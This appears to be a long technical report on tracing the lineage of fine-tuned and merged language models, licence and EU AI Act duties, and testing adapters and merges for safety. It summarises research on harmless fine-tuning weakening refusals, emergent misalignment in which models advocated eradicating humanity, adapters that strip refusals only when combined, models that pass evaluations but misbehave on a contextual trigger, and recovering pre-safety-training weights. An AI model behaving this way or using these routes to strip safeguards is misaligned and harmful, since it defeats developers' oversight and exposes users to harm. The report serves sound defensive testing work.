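Suppose M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −3) for a block in one model, and rows (−3, 0) and (1, −3) for the same block in an unrelated model. The two matrices have a cosine similarity of 18/19, or about 0.95, because their diagonals are the same. The subtraction leaves only a 1 in the top right corner of the first matrix and a 1 in the bottom left corner of the second, so the similarity falls to 0. The correction matters less in practice. On small GPT-2 models, it lowered the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

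An algorithm matches the blocks of one model to those of the other, and the final score is the average similarity over all the blocks. Two models count as related if their score is higher than any of the reference model's scores against a set of independently trained models.

The test separated related from unrelated models perfectly on the researchers' own benchmarks. Among language models with about 30 million parameters, every descendant scored at least 0.855, even after the researchers deleted 70% of its weights, and no unrelated model scored above 0.004. These results come from only three original models, and plain cosine similarity also separated the same pairs perfectly when nobody had disguised the models.

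The test on public models is more persuasive. Compared with LLaMA-2-7B, its chat version scored 0.995, and Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored at most 0.0004. With seven comparison models, the formal test only guarantees a false match rate of at most one in eight, so the size of the gap between related and independently trained models is better evidence.

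The score measures inherited weights by design, so it cannot link a distilled model to its teacher. A student that starts from fresh weights inherits none, and the distilled students in the benchmark scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. A student that starts from its teacher's base model, as in the number-list experiments on subliminal learning, should score as related, but it would score just as high if it had never been trained on the teacher's output.

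A low score does not prove that a model is unrelated, either. One attack on small networks reliably pushed a descendant's score below the threshold, but reduced the descendant's performance by 12%. Ordinary changes to the architecture can also hide a relationship. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right parent for all 13 public models in its main test, but it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

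Thakur and Khoury's score requires the two models to have the same depth and width. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, avoid this requirement by measuring the overall size of the weights in each layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They stretch the curves to the same length and correlate them. Across more than 110 pairs, this separated independent models, different sizes from one series, and models with a shared base more clearly than earlier methods did. A match between two sizes from one series presumably reflects a common training recipe, since neither model has to contain the other's weights.

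#### High similarity and false accusations

In January 2026, the head of another company accused the South Korean firm Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. He had found 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage answered with its training logs and checkpoints, and its chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion, Digital Today reported.

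That explanation is plausible, because two models whose parameters are all positive and of similar size will have a high cosine similarity whatever their origin. For example, the lists (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) have a similarity of 0.98 although their values are in opposite order. A similarity score therefore means little without scores from unrelated models to compare it with.

Another dispute in the same national AI project, which required models developed from scratch, concerned a single module. Critics found that the weights of the vision encoder in a Naver Cloud model closely matched those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver Cloud said the encoder was a compatible tool it could replace with its own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. The project later eliminated Naver Cloud.

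### Finding the parent

A relatedness score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family, called the *witness*.

Suppose a parent's weights are (0, 0), and fine-tuning moved one child to (1, 0) and another to (0, 1). An auditor has the parent and the first child, doesn't know which is which, and uses the second child as the witness. From the parent, the other two models lie in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the first child, the other two lie in the directions (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), whose similarity is 0.71 because both point at least partly back towards the parent. The auditor picks the model with the lower similarity as the parent.

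Real models have billions of weights, and separate fine-tuning runs usually move them in nearly unrelated directions. In the language models that Li and colleagues tested, the similarity between these directions averaged 0.023 when measured from the parent and 0.553 when measured from the child.

The rule can fail when the child has barely changed and the witness has changed a lot. If the child's change is a tenth as long as the witness's and the two directions have a similarity of 0.06, the auditor measures a similarity of 0.06 from the parent and 0.04 from the child, and picks the wrong one. The rule works if the similarity of the two changes is less than half the length of the child's change divided by the length of the witness's. In this example, that limit is 0.05.

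On 176 language models from 16 families, the method got 95.3% of decisions right with one witness, compared with 76.9% for a simpler rule based on the size of the weights. Averaging over every available witness raised accuracy to 99.4%. The answers used for scoring came from Hugging Face's metadata, so they may contain some of the errors that make such tests necessary.

These figures also apply only when the auditor already knows that one model is the other's parent. Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings is harder, and the method did this with 82.4% balanced accuracy. When Li and colleagues merged two siblings, the method usually placed the merged model below the family's root, but it does not identify which models were merged.

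### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Most merging methods add the parents' weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately, so anyone who has the merged model and the right candidate parents can solve for the proportions.

Suppose that two fine-tuned models have the task vectors (1, 0.2) and (0.1, 1), and that the merged model differs from their shared base by (0.73, 0.44). If the first model has the weight a and the weights sum to one, the second has the weight 1 − a. Each coordinate then gives an equation:

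a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.73

0.2a + (1 − a) = 0.44

Both equations give a = 0.7, so the merge is 70% of the first model and 30% of the second. If the second coordinate of the merged change had been 0.6, the second equation would have given a = 0.5, and the disagreement would suggest that something else went into the merge.

Bin Adil and Aamir do the same with about 500,000 numbers for each type of matrix. Their tool samples every model at the same positions, so the merged model's sample combines its parents' samples in the same proportions as the full merge. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

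The base model also counts as a candidate. If a developer adds two task vectors at full strength, each fine-tuned model has a coefficient of 1 and the base has −1. Requiring the coefficients to sum to one lets the tool subtract the base from every model and fit the resulting task vectors. Without this subtraction, the fit would be mostly noise, because models fine-tuned from the same base have raw weights with similarities of 0.99 or more.

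The most accurate published example is Monarch-7B, a merge of three models with known weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, so its largest error was 0.011. Yet it labelled the result "ambiguous". It calls a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single candidate, because an unrelated second candidate can remove about 25% by chance. Monarch-7B's mixture removed only 21.9%. The merging method had dropped some of the changes at random, and two of the parents were very similar.

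The tool's answer depends on the list of candidate models. For AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B, it correctly gave Monarch a weight of 1. When the list contained more distant ancestors but not Monarch, it gave one of them a weight of 0.44. That weight reflects shared ancestry and was not part of any merge recipe. The tool did not classify the result as a merge, but a user who looked only at the weights could easily misread them as a recipe. Only three published recipes were tested, so it's hard to say how often this would happen.

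### Recovering a base model that nobody published

Sometimes the parent itself is missing. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several LoRA versions of one model can be enough to reconstruct it, even after their publisher has merged the adapters into the weights. Each version is W plus a different low-rank change, so W is what they have in common. The method works as follows:

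1. Average the versions to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract the estimate from each version, and use the singular value decomposition to keep only the strongest r pieces of the difference. These are the estimated LoRA changes.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its version, and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

A base model's weights can be recovered from several fine-tuned versions without training data and without running the model. For Mistral-7B, this took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards and almost exactly reversed a round of preference training. The researchers presented it as a security problem, since a company that releases several such versions may let others recover the model from before its safety training. An auditor could use the recovered weights to look for the base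 among known models.

| Question | Test | What it needs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the models related? | Centred residual signature | Both models' weights, the same depth and width, and independent models for comparison | Which came first, or whether one taught the other |
| Which is the parent? | Witness overlap | Both models' weights and a third relative | What went into a merge |
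| What was mixed? | modelDNA's decomposition | Samples of the weights and a list of candidates | Parents missing from the list |
| What was the original base? | Recovery from LoRA versions | Several merged LoRA versions of one model | Who trained the base |

### What an adapter file shows by itself

None of these tests can identify the base model from a LoRA file alone. The merged weights are W + BA, and the file contains B and A but not W. The shapes of B and A rule out base models with a different width, but they can't distinguish Llama-3 from Llama-3.1. The configuration file usually names a base model, though this is only the publisher's claim.

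Merging the adapter into a suspected base and testing the result against that base would be circular. Thakur and Khoury's LoRA-merged models scored at least 0.996 against their base because their adapters had changed its weights so little. An auditor who merged the adapter into the wrong base would probably get a similar score against that base.

If one adapter is a lightly edited copy of another, their products BA should be similar, so comparing them can reveal the copy. Low similarity doesn't mean the adapters have different base models, because models fine-tuned from the same base tend to change in unrelated directions.

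The most practical test is to attach the adapter to each candidate base model and measure how well the adapter performs its task. The differences between closely related models may be small, since the adapter in the *ReLoRA* experiment still helped on every updated base. For a security recall, the base model on the user's server matters more than the adapter's original base. A flaw in the server model's weights is present whenever the adapter runs on it, even though the adapter's file doesn't contain the flaw.

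### Which licence terms carry over

Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause let people modify and redistribute a model. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence text and copyright notices, as Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026).

Jewitt and colleagues audited 4,077 models with these labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Only 5.75% of the applications that used those 3.2% preserved the notice. They argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence, which would leave the user without permission. A court might be more lenient towards someone who relied on the author's own label, but developers who want to comply cannot pass on a notice they never received.

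Some licences also require products to name the model they use. A user in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on the forum of the coding company Cursor, quotes the licence of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name, including those that use "any derivative works" of it.

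A merged model contains the base model's weights in altered form, so terms like these are clearly relevant. A separate adapter contains none of those weights, so its status depends on how the licence defines a derivative. Anyone who runs the adapter still needs the base model, so they have to comply with the base model's licence either way.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or images. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they become one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's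 training compute.

The one-third threshold is an indicative criterion for a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Other criteria apply if the original compute is unknown. These appear to be a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, the fixed amounts given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The new provider's duties, such as documentation and a summary of the training data, cover only the modification. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement.

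Almost no adapter will come near the threshold. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so training an adapter on 10 million tokens takes around a millionth of the compute used to train a base model on 15 trillion. Reaching the threshold of a third would take about 5 trillion tokens. Large experts could come closer. Each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 5% as many tokens as the public model, so someone who trained all seven would use 35% as many. FlexOlmo's public model is probably too small to count as general-purpose, but a larger system with the same proportions might raise the question of whether to add up the modules' compute.

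Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, seems to be well over the threshold. In March 2026, after users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The modification would then have used three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. Kimi's licence still applies to Cursor, because the quoted clause covers derivative works however much further training they have had. A lineage test could help to show that Composer 2 descends from Kimi, but a regulator would need Cursor's training records to check the compute figures.

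## Testing modules and their combinations for safety

A module with a known parent and a valid licence can still make its base model less safe, even when nobody intended harm. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the same weights that a module later changes.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

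| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Safety consistently weakened more in some categories, including malware and fraud, so an average over all 11 categories can understate the loss in the worst ones. The Llama-2 figures come from fine-tuning all the weights, so they are only indirect evidence about small adapters.

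Both models are old, but the problem remains. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) again found, in their own experiments, that fine-tuning on harmless samples alone could weaken the safety of instruction-tuned models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. If so, the model keeps much of what it needs to refuse, which would explain why developers can often restore refusals afterwards.

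Merging can also weaken safety. Hammoud and colleagues reported in 2024 that popular merging methods pass on a model's poor alignment (its failure to behave as its developers intended) along with its expertise. Safety can fall even when neither parent model behaves badly. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own base model in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the share of base weights rose, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell and then levelled off at roughly 43–60%, near the base models' scores. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

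The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The measured scores are consistent with this, but a model halfway between two others could still behave worse than both. Being as safe as the base model is also not enough for a company whose customers expect the safety of the instruction-tuned model.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

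In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, some of which advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

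*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect, so the flaws alone can't explain it. One theory is that the model picks up the bad intent that undisclosed flaws imply, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

Even a very small module can produce the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on risky financial advice. A rank-1 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be stored as only 8,192 numbers, so a module's file size is a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

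Low rank may even increase misalignment for some kinds of data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. With low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they fine-tuned all the weights. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time, so full fine-tuning doesn't prevent misalignment in general.

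Activation vectors can have a similar effect. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction associated with misaligned answers from one model and added it to another that shared only its original training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions.

#### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein trained LoRA adapters on insecure code for 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with over 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets. Overall, misbehaviour rose clearly in six models and little or not at all in the other two, with no obvious relationship to model size.

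These results conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a threshold at 200 billion. They also used many kinds of training data, and insecure code seems to be one of the weaker causes of misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively.

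The measurements need controls, though. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Among the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used misaligned code. They conclude that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment too. A developer who finds that 5% of a new module's coherent answers are misaligned can't tell whether the module's content is responsible without running the same test on the base model and a harmless control module.

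### Why two safe modules can be unsafe together

A refusal depends on the whole network. Early layers have to represent the request as harmful, and later layers have to turn that representation into a refusal. A module can disrupt any part of this process without removing that part.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying, and that for some harmful request the margin is 5. Adapter A lowers the margin by 3, and so does adapter B. With either adapter alone, the margin is 2 and the model still refuses. If the effects add up, the margin with both is 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, and the model complies. Each adapter alone would pass a test that records only whether the model refuses, but also recording the probability of refusal would show that each one removes more than half of the margin.

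The effects may not simply add up, either. Suppose that one adapter changes an early layer from W₁ to W₁ + P and the other changes a later layer from W₂ to W₂ + Q. Leaving out the non-linear function between the layers, the two together compute

(W₂ + Q)(W₁ + P) = W₂W₁ + W₂P + QW₁ + QP

The terms W₂P and QW₁ are the effects of each adapter alone. The term QP exists only when both are attached, so testing the adapters separately cannot measure it. Modules that work well together can still have this problem, which is different from the loss of capability that occurs when weight changes cancel in merged modules. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, showed that adapters that pass inspection separately can remove a model's refusals when combined.

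### The number of combinations

Since separate tests are not enough, an operator of a public hub might want to test every pair. With 10,000 modules, the number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

Testing every pair in a library of 10,000 modules would take a single processor about 95 years at one minute per pair. A well-funded operator could test every pair once in about 35 days with a thousand processors. But there are about 167 billion sets of three, which would take the same thousand processors about 317 years at the same rate. Each new module also adds 10,000 pairs, or about a week of work for one processor.

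A minute is also optimistic, because Domingues and colleagues use 3,202 test items and generate ten answers to each free-form prompt. The adapters in each pair can also be applied at many strengths, and a pair that is safe with both at half strength may not be at full strength.

An application developer has a much easier task, because users only encounter the combinations that the application loads. Twenty modules can form over a million sets, but the application may need only 30 of those sets. Testing all 30 thoroughly would take 60 hours, at two hours each.

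The practical approach is therefore to test the combinations the application will use and record them in a fixed list. Each entry should identify the base model and the modules by their hashes, and include each module's strength, the merging method, the system prompt and the test results. The server can then reject any combination that isn't listed. If any part of a combination changes, including the base model, the new combination needs to be tested.

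Learned routers are hard to use with a list of approved combinations. A router that can pick any three of 48 adapters can produce 17,296 sets, and it can apply each set at many different strengths. The developer can limit the router to approved sets and strengths, with a single tested adapter as the fallback, but this gives up some of the flexibility that makes routers attractive.

### A test procedure

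The order below starts with the cheaper tests, so that a bad module drops out before anyone spends time on its combinations.

| Step | What to do | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Module alone | Attach the module to the exact base model, and compare its task and safety scores with those of the base model and, if possible, a harmless control module | That it is safe beside other modules or on an updated base |
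| 2. Exact combination | Repeat the tests with the files, strengths, router and system prompt that users will get | That any other combination is safe, including the same modules at other strengths |
| 3. Unrelated behaviour | Ask questions outside every module's subject, and score several kinds of misbehaviour separately | That no particular phrase or context brings out misbehaviour |
| 4. Refusals and excessive refusals | Send harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | That the model gives safe answers to ordinary questions, or refuses harmful requests worded differently |
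| 5. Monitoring in use | Record which combination produced each answer, watch for changes in refusal rates and review a sample | That the answers nobody reviewed or reported were safe |

#### Unrelated behaviour

A combination that reliably refuses harmful requests still needs the third step, because it may give harmful answers to harmless questions, which a refusal test can't detect. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models had this problem. When they tried StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, on these models, they found no strong signal, as the models' answers to harmful questions had changed little.

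Domingues and colleagues provide a good model for testing unrelated behaviour. They measure eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and leave out any question on the subject of the training data. If the base model misbehaves at a rate r and the modified model at a rate r′, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

so an increase from 60% to 80% gives (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The modified model has made half of the increase that was still possible. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no shift.

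A single overall score can miss large differences in specific kinds of misbehaviour. Averaged over the eight models, the adapters trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of adapters with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

A module may also make the model worse at everything, which can look like misalignment. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed (0.001). Domingues and colleagues suggest that this is because the adapters could alter attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, another kind of module might affect the model more.

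Even a detailed test can miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treated models passed standard evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt contained a contextual trigger. Traits that a module can inherit from its teacher are also easy to miss unless someone tests for them specifically.

#### Refusals

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so the fourth step has to include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests should both stay close to those of the original model.

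A small safety test can miss rare unsafe answers. If a combination gives no unsafe answers to 330 harmful requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 such requests from users would produce about 900 unsafe answers. The rate in real use could be even higher, because the calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what users will ask, and users who want a harmful answer will try other wordings.

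### Protecting safety when training and merging

The simplest protection during training is to add examples of good refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the original model's 5.5%. Doubling the examples from 500 to 1,000 evidently didn't help.

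Stopping training early may work better against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. On average, that version had learned 93% of the task, and the worst case was 75%. For GPT-4o, where they could not save intermediate versions, they cut the learning rate to 3% of normal, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The task was to write insecure code, so a developer would have to measure again how much performance is lost when training a useful skill.

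Repair after training is harder to judge. In Rao and colleagues' first experiment, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to repair a misaligned model, and the repair seemed to last through more training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, training on bad advice made the repaired model misaligned again.

Other defences act on the merge itself. Hammoud and colleagues proposed using safety data as well as task data to set the merging proportions. MergeAlign, from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, interpolates between two task vectors, one from a model trained in a specialist subject and one from a model trained to be safe. In its simplest form, this is

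θ = θ_base + (1 − λ)τ_domain + λτ_safety

If τ_domain is (2, −1), τ_safety is (0, 2) and λ is 0.5, the merged change is (1, 0.5). The first weight keeps half of its specialist change, and the second moves in the opposite direction, so any skill that depended on its original change would suffer. In practice the loss seems to be small. An earlier version of the paper reports large improvements in alignment for Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, with little or no loss on tests of those subjects, although those tests would not detect a loss elsewhere.

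*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) compares each fine-tuned layer with safe behaviour by cosine similarity, and merges in the corresponding layer of a safety-trained model only where the fine-tuned layer has moved too far away. The other layers are left unchanged, so this should preserve more of the skill than interpolating every layer. However, it assumes that safety problems show up in individual layers, and the problem caused by the term QP above may not.

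Merging methods designed only to preserve skills do not solve this. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods failed to resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *AlignMerge* (2025) tries to do both by keeping the merged model close to a safety-trained expert without copying that expert's blanket refusals, such as refusing to discuss protests at all. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that strong corrections made with task vectors often make the model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while cautious ones may leave the safety problem in place.

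A defence can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by steering a model away from the misaligned direction while they trained it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held in three training runs. Li, Liu and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against problems introduced at another. Developers should therefore treat a safety patch as one more module, and test the patched combination from the second step onwards before adding it to the approved list.

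## Keeping hazardous capabilities in removable modules

Modules can weaken a model's safety, but they can also limit what a model can do. A scientist who develops vaccines needs much of the knowledge that could help someone else build a biological weapon. If a developer could keep that knowledge in one module, it could give approved users a model with the module attached and everyone else the same model without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call the set of capabilities a deployment offers its *capability profile*.

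Developers already have several ways to withhold a capability, each with a weakness:

| Method | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and output filters | Stops the model from giving certain answers | The knowledge stays in the weights, where jailbreaks and fine-tuning can reach it |
| Unlearning after training | Changes the weights until the model does badly on hazardous text | Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring the knowledge back |
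| Separate models trained on filtered data | Keeps hazardous text out of training | Every profile needs its own training run |
| Adapters on a filtered base model | Teaches each hazardous subject to one adapter | A small adapter may not be able to learn as much as pretraining teaches |

Roland and colleagues use filtering as the standard for judging the other methods, because fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that a model never had. Their own method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is meant to achieve the same result for many profiles with one training run.

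### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to decide which weights each training text may change. The method multiplies each weight's gradient, the adjustment that would reduce the error, by a number that depends on the text, usually 1 or 0.

Suppose one weight belongs to the general part of a network and another to its virology part, and training on a virology paper produces gradients of 0.4 and 0.6 for them. The developer multiplies the first gradient by 0 and the second by 1, so only the virology weight changes. Both weights still help to compute the output, so the virology part learns to add to what the general part already does, and the developer can delete the virology part later.

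In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers acknowledged that routing followed by deletion had hurt a small story-writing model a lot. This early version blocked gradients at the activations, which also kept them from reaching earlier layers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead blocked them at individual parameters, which did less damage to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep.

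### How GRAM works

GRAM adds several small networks, the auxiliary modules, beside the feed-forward network in each layer of a transformer. The original feed-forward network is the *core*. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

Here Eᵢ is one of the parts, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router, because the label on the training data determines which modules run.

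| Training data | Parts that run | Parts that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, with probability p_cr, one random auxiliary module | All the parts that run |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, and the core with probability p_as |

In the last column, "the core" also covers the attention layers, embeddings and everything else that the modules share.

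The probability p_as controls how much the shared weights learn from specialised text. At 0, they learn nothing from it directly, which gives the strongest separation. At 0.5, half of the virology batches also update the shared weights. This helps the shared weights support the virology module, but some virology knowledge may end up outside the module. FlexOlmo is stricter and keeps its public model frozen, while EMO lets every document train the shared layers.

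The probability p_cr prepares the core for different profiles. If the core trained only with all modules off, switching one on would disrupt its general work. If a module were always on during training, the core would come to rely on it.

When a user doesn't have access to virology, the provider sets the virology module's m to 0 in every layer. Before releasing a model publicly, the developer can delete the module from the file.

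### Measuring how much is left

Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss (its average prediction error) on each subject as training proceeds. For any other model, they then find the point at which the baseline had the same loss:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach this model's loss / baseline steps needed to reach its own final loss

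If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 steps, the model's compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts better than the finished baseline.

A removed skill's ratio means little until one compares it with the ratio for a filtered model. A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 40% of the skill has gone, because loss falls slowly late in training. If loss is proportional to the number of steps to the power −0.1, the loss after 60% of training is only about 5% higher than the final loss (0.6^(−0.1) = 1.05). Even perfect removal would not bring the ratio to 0, because general text teaches grammar and common words, which also help to predict virology papers.

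### The small-story test

The first experiment trained a 26-million-parameter model on about 2 million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules, and the other 44 formed the core data. Roland and colleagues tested five profiles, one with the core alone and four with one extra topic each. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

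| Method | Core topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored within 0.02 of filtering in every column. The LoRA branches, which are adapters trained on a core-only model, scored lower on the removed topics but were also clearly worse on the core. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text, but brief fine-tuning reversed nearly all of its effect.

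In one sample, a boy hears a whirring sound outside his home before dawn. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The two probabilities had the expected effects. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also increased it for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone and 0.87 with a module on. Intermediate values of p_cr brought both scores to about 0.93, and at 1 the score for the core alone fell to 0.79.

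### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters. Its core data was 16 billion tokens of web text, program code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp had about 40 million tokens and one module each. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The core data included general papers in the same format as the specialised ones, so that a module could not score well just by learning that format.

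GRAM again nearly matched filtering on core, retained and removed subjects. To test whether removed capabilities could be recovered, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from a removed subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, whereas MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

The reported fivefold saving arises because filtering needed five training runs to produce the five profiles, while GRAM needed one. The saving would grow with more profiles. Four modules that a provider can switch on and off independently give 2⁴ = 16 profiles, and filtering would need a run for each. However, each module has 49.2 million parameters, so serving all four makes the model about a quarter larger.

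#### Is GRAM better than ordinary adapters?

LoRA branches gave the same fivefold saving and, in this test, matched GRAM on core, retained and removed subjects. A developer with fully labelled data and one module per user therefore has little reason to choose GRAM, which is more complicated. Roland and colleagues warn that their setting favours LoRA, because the specialised data was only 1% of the total and the models were trained on it only once.

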